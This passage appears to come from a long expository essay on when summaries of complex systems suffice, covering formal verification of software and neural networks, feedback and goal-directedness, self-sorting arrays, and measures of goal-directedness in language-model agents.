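In his 1962 paper "The Architecture of Complexity", the economist Herbert Simon suggested why summaries are so often useful. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the differences between rooms last much longer. During the first hour, each room changes almost independently of the others. After that, a room affects its neighbours only through its average temperature, so a forecaster needs only one number per room, however many cubicles it contains.

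The approximation depends on the insulation. If someone removes a wall, one number per room is no longer enough. A summary may also seem reliable only because nobody has yet tried a case where the details matter, as in an example from Schmickl's study of the Game of Life.

Schmickl ran 3,030 games from random starts on a grid of 201 by 201 cells. For starting densities between about 7% and 70%, the share of live cells nearly always ended up close to 2.9%. His failed estimate from the rule for single cells was 43.75%, because he expected the population to grow when cells have three live neighbours on average and shrink when they have four. The model he fitted to the results is an equation that ecologists use for animals that have trouble reproducing when they are rare:

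change in N per step = R · (N/A − 1) · (1 − N/C) · N

Here N is the number of live cells, C is the number at which the population settles, and A is the threshold below which it dies out. With C = 1,172, A = 1,000 and R = 0.00075, the equation fit well with how the populations changed over time across the whole range of starting densities.

Schmickl chose C and A to match the levels he had observed, so we should expect the equation to match them too. A harder test comes from games he started with ten R-pentominoes, or 50 live cells in all. Since 50 is far below 1,000, the equation implies that these populations should die out, but they grew until about 2.4% of the grid was alive. Fifty cells scattered at random would almost always die out. The number of live cells is therefore not enough to predict the later number, because their arrangement also matters. The equation worked for random starts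 because those all have similar arrangements.

Estimates based on the rule for single cells are sometimes more accurate than this. Schmickl tested the same kind of reasoning on two variants of the Game of Life. The estimates were 56% for the first and 31% for the second, and the actual figures were 51% and 27%.

### When the details below make no difference

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define exactly what it means for a summary to need nothing from the level below. Let X be the detailed process and Z a summary of it. Z is *informationally closed* if its own history predicts its future as well as the history of X does:

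I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

*I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The number of live cells in the Game of Life fails this test.

To define *causal closure*, we sort the detailed histories of X into classes, putting two in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything Z might do next. We then sort the histories of Z by the same criterion. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes match. Every difference in X that affects Z's future is then visible in Z, and someone can change Z's future by acting on Z alone. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They add that the claim about interventions holds only if X includes everything relevant. If X leaves something out, closure shows only that the details in X don't improve forecasts of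 Z.

Each set of classes also defines a machine, with the classes as its states. Z is *computationally closed* if merging some states of X's machine produces Z's machine. For example, if a device consists of two independent machines, ignoring one leaves a complete description of the other. Causal closure guarantees computational closure when Z summarises the present state of X. The reverse is not true, because the merged machine may omit details that would help to predict Z.

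Ordinary software comes very close to causal closure. Suppose a program controls a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. Inserting a coin unlocks it, and pushing through locks it again. The computer stores the state as a voltage, which might be 0.02 volts on one occasion and 0.05 on another, and the bit could be in any of a billion places in memory. Someone who already knows that the turnstile is locked and that a customer has just inserted a coin doesn't need these details to predict its next state. Rosas and colleagues give the simpler example of the instruction c = a + b, whose result depends on the values of a and b and not on the physics of the transistors.

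Hardware detail can therefore be both insufficient for predicting high-level behaviour and irrelevant to it. Someone who knows the turnstile program does not need a list of the computer's gates to predict how the turnstile will behave.

Closure depends on what someone wants to predict. The exact voltages matter for predicting how hot the chip gets, for example. A closed summary can still be hard to predict. When a laptop runs Rule 30, the row of cells is closed because the next row can be worked out without knowing any voltages, but there is no known shortcut to the billionth row. Some closed summaries are also useless. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is closed, because no detail of the system helps to predict it.

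### Proving a property one part at a time

Engineers can also design a system so that they can prove some of its properties. In a method called compositional verification, they give each part a *contract*, which states what the part may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If each part's guarantees cover the assumptions of the parts that depend on it, a proof about the whole system can use the contracts alone.

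The adder shows how much work this can save. A 64-bit version has 64 full adders in a row and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. The contract for a full adder is that if its inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

a + b + c = sum + 2 × carry out.

There are only eight combinations of inputs, so a person can check the nine gates against the contract in a few minutes. Now suppose the first k columns work, meaning that the numbers A and B formed by their digits satisfy

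A + B = S + 2ᵏc,

where S is the number formed by the sum digits and c is the carry into the next column. If that column has digits a and b, including it adds 2ᵏ(a + b) to the left-hand side, giving a total of S + 2ᵏ(a + b + c). By the contract, this equals S + 2ᵏ × sum + 2ᵏ⁺¹ × carry out. The equation therefore holds for k + 1 columns too. It holds trivially for zero columns, with no carry coming in, so it holds for any number. Eight cases and a few lines of algebra settle the behaviour of 576 gates. The second half of the proof doesn't mention NAND, so it would remain valid for full adders built in some other way.

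### A kernel and a compiler

Engineers have used similar methods for software that people rely on. A *kernel* is the central part of an operating system. It controls the memory and decides what each program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, always behaves as its specification requires. A computer checked the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long. The proof implies, for example, that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer and that every request to it eventually finishes. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to assume a correct compiler for some processors, and proved that the kernel can prevent programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission.

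Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years. The proof took about twenty, including roughly nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and work on the proof uncovered another 144. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proving theorems about seL4, which might eventually reduce the work required.

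CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began in the 2000s, translates C programs into machine instructions. Its main theorem is that any output it produces from a C program with a defined meaning behaves in a way the program allows. The theorem does not cover programs that do something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert translates in about twenty passes. Leroy's team proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, then combined these proofs to cover the whole translation. The full proof is about 100,000 lines long and took about six person-years.

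In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with randomly generated programs. They found wrong translations in every ordinary compiler. In CompCert they found a few errors in parts that the proof did not yet cover, but none in the verified passes after about six years of processor time.

These proofs are consistent with Rice's theorem, because Klein's and Leroy's teams each had only one program to prove correct. Each team could also choose its program's design and rewrite the code when a proof became too difficult. The seL4 team made 54 changes just to make the proof easier.

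### Where the guarantees stop

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification might not capture what people wanted. Suppose a programmer requires only that a sorting program's output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. To exclude that program, the programmer must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

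Similar gaps occur in serious projects. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. They traced the bugs to incorrect specifications, faulty verification tools and false assumptions about the unverified software around the verified parts. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

Hardware can also depart from the description that a proof assumes. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away and needs refreshing many times a second. A program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can drain charge from the neighbouring rows fast enough to flip bits before the next refresh. Yoongu Kim and colleagues demonstrated this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 2014. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases after only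 139,000 reads.

Anyone who predicts a program's behavior from its code assumes that reading memory does not change it, and correctness proofs normally make the same assumption. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, of Google, used Rowhammer, a technique in which repeatedly reading some memory cells flips bits in nearby ones. They flipped bits in the tables that control which memory a program can access, and gained complete control of a computer running Linux. The attack did not require a bug in the operating system. The software level was no longer closed, because its next state also depended on how close together certain bits were on a chip. Hardware details can therefore be ignored only while the hardware works as designed, and someone who wants a guarantee has to check that separately.

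### How large a neural network can people verify?

A trained neural network is much harder to verify part by part, because nobody wrote contracts for its units. Unless researchers can recover something like contracts from the weights, a verifier has to work with the arithmetic of the whole network. A typical question is whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most some small amount per pixel. There are far too many such images to test individually.

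Neural network verifiers calculate bounds that cover all the possible inputs at once. Suppose a unit receives x and y and computes max(0, x − y), where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.1 and 0.5. These bounds are safe but can be loose. If an earlier layer computed y as x − 0.3, the output is always exactly 0.3. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so the best tools keep track of some of the relationships between values. If they still can't tell whether a unit's sum is positive or negative, they consider each case separately, and twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases.

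An annual competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The tool in second place settled 3,108, and its two developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Results for some of the sets of questions were:

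| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming tools | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

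The overall success rate makes the tools look better than they are, since nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. The number of weights is also a poor predictor of difficulty. In the table, the tools did better on networks with tens of millions of weights and few varying inputs than on much smaller networks with thousands of varying inputs. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million weights in both 2025 and 2026.

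Most of the properties are narrow. For the database networks, they include limits on the error and the requirement that a larger input give a larger output. For image classifiers, the usual property is that small changes to a picture don't change the answer, which does not show the answer was right. The sentence classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The property is that the classifier recognises every point in a region around paraphrases of the question. It was false in 662 of the 1,080 cases. Even a proof would cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

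Many of the tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that a network's answer near a boundary can depend on the software that runs it. The tools can also have bugs. One tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require, for every claim that a property holds, a proof that a separate program could check, as is done for seL4.

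Transformers are even harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two image transformers that their designers kept small for this reason. The models have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, to check whether its most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The method confirmed this for 20 of 50 samples, with changes of up to 0.002. Its bounds include a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after the lower value led to false confirmations. They tested the new value by random sampling and deliberate attempts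 to find exceptions, so the confirmations are strong evidence but not proof. Current large language models have at least ten billion weights, and nobody knows how to express the properties people most want from them, such as never helping with a crime, as conditions on numbers.

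## Can parts without goals make up a system that pursues one?

The four-bit adder gives the right sum as long as every gate works, but it doesn't compensate if someone holds one of its wires at the wrong value. A goal-directed system does compensate for interference. The simplest way to build one from parts without goals is *feedback*, in which the result of an action affects the next action.

### Behaviour corrected by error

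*The Things We Do* introduces feedback with the example of a flush toilet. When the tank empties, a float sinks with the water and opens a valve. Water flows in until the rising float closes the valve. If the tank leaks, the float sinks slightly and the valve lets in enough water to replace the loss. The float and the valve can keep the tank full only when they are connected in a loop.

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The three called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition.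 A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement, however orderly, approaches no final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, so they also defined a narrower class of behaviour, controlled at each moment by the difference between the present state and the goal. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. A torpedo guided this way responds to its present error, so the definition avoids the old objection that purposes cannot explain behaviour because a goal lies in the future and cannot cause anything now. They concluded that purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism.

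A thermostat works in the same way. Suppose it turns a heater on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and leaves it as it is in between. If someone opens a window, the room cools to 19 sooner, so the heater runs for more of each hour. A timer that ran the heater for twenty minutes an hour might keep the same room comfortable on an average day, but it would not run the heater longer when someone opened a window.

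Feedback can also increase the error. Suppose a controller corrects k times the error at each step, leaving 1 − k times the old error. If k is 0.5, an error of 4 shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If k is 2.5, the same error becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that overshoots a moving light in this way, swinging further each time until it misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

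In all these examples, the target comes from outside the system, as when a person sets the thermostat's dial. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has a target, but not how it comes to act on one target rather than another. Some biologists think only organisms can have goals of their own.

### A machine that rewires itself

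In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that could change its own connections. It had four units, each with a needle that could swing to either side. The position of each needle set an electric current that pushed on all four needles. The machine was stable if the needles returned to the centre after a disturbance.

Its stability depended on the connections. Suppose needle A pushes needle B in the same direction, while B pushes A in the opposite direction. When A moves, B then pushes it back. Reversing one of the connections makes each needle push the other further in the direction it is already moving, and if the pushes are strong enough, both swing to their limits.

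Ashby gave each unit a switch with 25 positions, which set connections to values he had taken from a table of random numbers. Whenever a needle strayed too far from the centre, its unit moved the switch to the next position. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and they kept moving until they reached one that held all the needles near the centre. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the needles swung away, the switches moved, and the machine eventually settled again with different connections.

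Ashby built in the limits on the needles, but he did not choose the connections that would keep the needles within them. The machine searched for those connections blindly, and Ashby knew that such a search would take too long in a large machine. If each unit had an even chance of settling on each attempt, and all had to settle at once, four units would need about 16 attempts on average and a hundred would need about 10³⁰. A large machine would have to let small groups of units settle separately.

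### Two sensors and two motors

A system can pursue something without storing a description of it. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each back wheel. In one design, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster.

If a lamp is ahead of the cart and to the left, the left sensor might read 6 and the right sensor 4. Each reading sets the speed of the opposite wheel in centimetres per second, so the right wheel moves at 6 and the left at 4. With wheels 10 centimetres apart, the cart turns left by (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. Once it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it drives straight. It also speeds up as the light gets brighter, so it eventually hits the lamp. If someone knocks the cart sideways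 or moves the lamp, the readings become unequal and the cart turns again.

No part of the cart records where the lamp is or that the cart should go there. Connecting each sensor to the wheel on its own side would make the cart turn away from the light. Braitenberg argued that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its wiring by watching it, and that people who try to work it out this way tend to overestimate how complicated the machine is.

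### Why a ball in a bowl is different

Recovering from a disturbance is weak evidence of a goal, because a ball pushed away from the bottom of a bowl also returns there, from any side. In 1890 William James suggested a harder test, which is whether something finds another route when its path is blocked. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet will press against a card in their way forever, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds another way to reach her. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) quotes James's definition of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it.

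Another test is to make the result of an action less desirable. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats whose illness had no connection with the pellets. The lever produced no pellets during this test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by getting pellets they now disliked. Adams later found that rats with much more training pressed about as much whether or not the pellets had made them ill, because their pressing had become a habit.

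The tests give different results for the systems above:

| System | Recovers from a push? | Gets round an obstacle? | Adjusts if its actions start having the opposite effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | No | It takes no actions |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Light-seeking cart | Yes | No | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Sometimes, by random search | Yes, by random search |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it learns the new effect |

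If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. The cart would press against a pane of glass in front of the lamp, as James's filings do. These systems are goal-directed only in a narrow range of conditions, but engineers can widen that range by adding parts that are just as simple.

### Numbers that sort themselves

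Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in programs that computer science students learn in their first year. These programs put a list of numbers in order, normally by having one controller move the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues made each number a "cell" that moves itself by one of three rules:

- **Bubble sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
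- **Insertion sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller and all the cells to its left are already in order.
- **Selection sort:** a cell has a target position, which starts at the left end. If the number there is larger, they swap. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

The researchers ran each version 100 times on arrays of 100 numbers in random order, and all three sorted them. They then damaged some cells. One kind of damaged cell never started a swap, but its neighbours could still move it. The other kind could not move at all. All the self-sorting versions ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs. An error here is a number smaller than the one on its left, and these are the average numbers of errors for two of the rules:

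| Damaged cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Several of these results follow from the rules. In the bubble version, either of two neighbours can start a swap. If only one cell is damaged but movable, every pair still has a working member, so the array must end up fully sorted. With more damaged cells, two of them can end up next to each other in the wrong order, and neither can start the swap. Three cells in a row make only two neighbouring pairs, so three damaged cells can leave at most two errors. The reported average of 2.64 is above that limit, so it must have another cause, such as runs that stopped too early.

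In the bubble version, an immovable cell acts as a wall because numbers move only one place at a time. Each side sorts separately, so the largest number on the left ends up against the wall, as does the smallest on the right. This usually produces two errors per wall, close to the figures in the table. In the selection version, cells can jump over the wall, so usually only the stuck number is out of place, producing one error.

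A bubble or insertion swap puts one pair of numbers in the right order and doesn't change the order of any other pair, so the number of swaps equals the number of pairs that start in the wrong order. A hundred numbers form 4,950 pairs, and in a random arrangement half of them, or 2,475, are in the wrong order on average. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 2,448.8 swaps for bubble sort, 2,482.8 for insertion sort and 2,476.02 for arrays that mixed the two.

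### Did the numbers go backwards to get ahead?

Zhang and colleagues also reported "delayed gratification", in which an array moved away from its goal for a while and later gained more than it had lost. They measured progress by the share of cells larger than their left neighbour, and scored each backward movement as the later gain minus the loss, divided by the loss. The bubble version's average score rose from 0.24 with no damaged cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The insertion version's score rose from 1.1 to 1.19, while the selection version's showed no clear trend. The researchers took the increases as evidence that the arrays were going around obstacles, because aimless backtracking should not depend on the damage.

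The backward movement also occurred in undamaged arrays and in the ordinary programs. A bubble sort of four numbers shows why:

| Array | Cells larger than their left neighbour (the first always counts) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The array gets worse before it gets better by the researchers' measure, but it improves with every swap if we instead count the pairs in the wrong order. A bubble or insertion array can never move backwards on this count, even if it contains damaged cells. In this respect it is more like a ball rolling downhill than like Romeo looking for a way around the wall.

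This doesn't explain why the scores rose with damage. A suitable control would be a program that repeatedly picks a random pair of neighbours in the wrong order and swaps them unless the damage prevents it. If its scores also rose with damage, blocked swaps alone would be enough to explain the trend. *Truth Bubbles*, a personal notebook, gives some reason to expect this. It applies the same kind of analysis to radix sort, another standard method, on arrays of 16 numbers and reports delayed gratification scores of 80–100%. The common form of radix sort orders numbers by their last digit first, so whether or not there is an obstacle, it turns 19, 21, 32 into 21, 32, 19 before restoring the order.

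### Clusters in mixed arrays

Zhang and colleagues then randomly gave different rules to different cells in the same array. The arrays still sorted themselves, but partway through, cells with the same rule tended to be next to each other, although no rule refers to another cell's rule. The share of neighbours with the same rule started at about 0.5 and peaked at 0.72 in arrays mixing bubble and selection sort, 0.69 for selection and insertion, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion.

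As a control, the researchers gave the cells two different labels but the same rule. The corresponding peaks were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61, so having different rules raised the peaks by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04. A control peak above 0.5 is unsurprising, since the highest point of a fluctuating quantity is usually above its average.

Differences in speed could produce clusters. Selection cells can jump many places in one swap, so they reach their part of the array before the slower cells. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, which allows clusters to remain after sorting. Clusters remained in the two mixtures that contained selection cells, at 0.65 and 0.70, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast. The researchers accept that speed may explain the clusters. A direct test would give every cell the same rule but make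 half of them slower.

When two types of cell had opposite goals, one sorting upwards and the other downwards, the arrays stopped in a mixed order that met neither goal. The share of cells in increasing order ended at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on which two sorting rules were paired.

Much of the public criticism of this work has come from podcasts and forums. In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim draws on a podcast episode by Hall (2026), *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, and objects that giving each number its own rule creates a new program, so the results are not discoveries about the familiar algorithms. This is true of the clusters, which cannot form under a single controller, but less true of the backtracking, which also appeared in the ordinary programs. vladiim also writes that "of course" such cells will separate,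 though this is easier to see once the experiment has been done.

Zhang and colleagues agree that everything the arrays do follows from their rules. The experiment is a good example of local rules producing an order that no cell has as its target. But people chose the rules because they produce sorted lists, and the evidence that the arrays solve further problems on their own is weak.

### From cells to tissues

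Groups of living cells can do much more. Fields and Levin describe flatworms in a solution of barium, a chemical they do not encounter in the wild. The worms' heads break down, but the worms then grow new heads that barium does not harm. Only a handful of genes differ in activity between the two kinds of head, and nobody knows how the cells find the right genes among so many.

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, simulated how a group of cells might acquire a larger goal than its members have. Each cell in their two-dimensional tissue had to keep its energy above zero and could exchange chemical signals with its neighbours. Every cell used the same small neural network to control these exchanges. A cell was red if it held up to 5 units of one chemical, white from 5 to 10 and blue above 10. The researchers evolved the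 networks by selecting for tissues that came closest to the three stripes of the French flag.

The evolved tissues formed the stripes, remained stable for a long time and repaired the pattern after disturbances, although the researchers had not selected for stability or repair. This is a clearer case of recovery than the sorting arrays. But the simulation gave the cells energy according to how closely the whole tissue matched the flag, and one of the eleven inputs to each cell's network was the difference between the size of its patch of colour and the size of a correct stripe. So although the cells did not need a goal beyond staying alive, the researchers built information about the larger goal into the cells' surroundings and inputs.

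### Do goals depend on who is watching?

Dennett proposed that we can predict a system's behavior in three ways. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would achieve those goals if the beliefs were true. A person playing against a chess program can use the intentional stance without knowing anything about its hardware or code. In Dennett's view, a system has goals if this way of predicting its behavior works reliably and well. Treating a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, by contrast, predicts nothing we did not already know.

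One objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer. Beings who could predict every particle might never need to mention goals, so perhaps we have goals only relative to observers with limited abilities. Dennett replied that such beings would miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact movements of a person phoning a stockbroker to buy shares, but without the intentional stance they would not see that very different movements, such as typing an email, would have placed the same order. The buyer could get the same result in these different ways no matter who was watching.

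Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the more specific objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, for example, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. Experiments such as replacing the cheese with other food can distinguish some of these goals, but there will always be a finer distinction that researchers have not tested.

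The objection does show that observers choose which goals to test. But once they have chosen a goal and a set of situations, they cannot choose how well that goal predicts the system's behaviour. Fields and Levin similarly treat statements about a system's goals as engineering claims, which should be judged by how well they help people predict and control the system.

### Measuring the pull of the cheese

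In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's idea to put a number on how goal-directed a system is. They start with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a value, and measure how much better it predicts the system's choices than assuming that the choices are random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The measure needs to predict a mouse that is trying to reach the cheese but isn't perfect at it, so it assumes that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

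p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, p approaches 1. Of all the policies that get the cheese equally often, this formula gives the most random one, so it adds no other assumptions about the mouse.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The value of β that fits best is ln 2, which gives p = 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

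| What the mouse does | Score |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes towards the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict where the mouse will go. The measure therefore separates having a goal from merely being predictable. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest possible score, because its behaviour depends on the cheese as strongly as that of a mouse that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give the cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

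A system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. This deals with one of Rajcic and Søgaard's puzzles, a stone in the maze that technically does the best it can by staying still. But researchers may miss a goal if they measure the wrong outcomes. If they count a system's own actions as outcomes, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there is little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. The calculation may also become impractical for large systems.

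The measure is also limited because it compares a goal's predictions with those of random choice. Braitenberg's cart would score highly for approaching the lamp, although its wiring diagram predicts its movements at least as well as the goal does. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour, but not that the system represents that goal.

### Goals in language-model agents

Task performance alone is a poor measure of goal-directedness because a system may fail through lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model's performance with what its own skills should have allowed:

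goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with those skills − random result).

The researchers tested the models on simulated building blocks. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks' heights only roughly, but as often as it liked. The researchers tested its measuring skill separately. If random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model reaches 16 when its measuring skill would let it reach 17, its score is one half.

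Most of the models fell short of a full score, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, mainly on models that did not reason at length before acting, so the results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

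Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used mazes to test GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on familiar layouts.

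The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run, which shows that it could take a detour to reach a later result. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key in about two-thirds of runs. This was a little like the behaviour of the overtrained rats, which kept pressing the lever after the result had lost its value.

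Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the numbers inside the model. The classifiers could recover a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves broadly agreed with the map. After the model had reasoned in text, its internal numbers held less information about the map and more about the next move. The model therefore contains information about where its goal is, unlike Braitenberg's cart. To show that this information guides its moves, researchers would have to change the map inside the model and see whether the model heads somewhere else.

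### Is unpredictability the basis of agency?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, proposes that agency depends on a limit to prediction. He calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that help generate its actions and don't depend only on its present input, and if it both senses and changes its environment. He argues that such a system can simulate a universal Turing machine, using its environment as the tape. There would then be no general method for answering some questions about its future, such as whether it will ever reach a certain state, and some of its behaviour would be computationally irreducible.

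A thermostat is a counterexample to the claim that an autonomous system must be universal. Between 19 and 21 degrees, whether it runs the heater depends on whether the heater was already on, so it has an internal state that helps determine its action. It also senses the temperature and changes it. But a device with two states and only a heater to control cannot use a room as the tape of a universal machine. Azadi avoids this problem in one of his theorems by adding the assumption that the system can achieve arbitrary goals. A system that could carry out any computation as a goal would have to be universal, but this follows from the added assumption, not from the definition of autonomy.

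Even if the argument showed that autonomous systems are unpredictable, an unpredictable system might still not be autonomous. Azadi's own example of an irreducible process, Rule 110, updates a row of cells without pursuing a goal. He also lists rules that are well adapted to a goal as a separate condition for agency to emerge, so irreducibility does not supply the goal.

Goal-directedness often makes the outcome of a system's behavior easier to predict. Someone who knows a thermostat's setting can forecast the room's temperature without knowing who will open the windows or when. It is hard to predict a strong chess program's individual moves, but easy to predict that it will beat a beginner.

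Azadi is more convincing when he says that an agent in an unpredictable environment has to find its way by acting. A torpedo on a preset course needs an accurate forecast of where the ship will be, but one that keeps correcting its course can follow a ship whose captain has not yet decided which way to turn.

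## Can a fixed set of simple rules keep producing new things?

An open-ended system has to keep producing new kinds of things. A torpedo that corrects its own course does not qualify, because it only chases ships, even though it may never take the same path twice. It is hard to say what makes something a new kind, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres et al., 2025) reports that researchers still do not fully agree on how to define open-endedness. Some think it is enough for new things to keep appearing, while others also require that complexity can grow without limit.

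### New compared with what?

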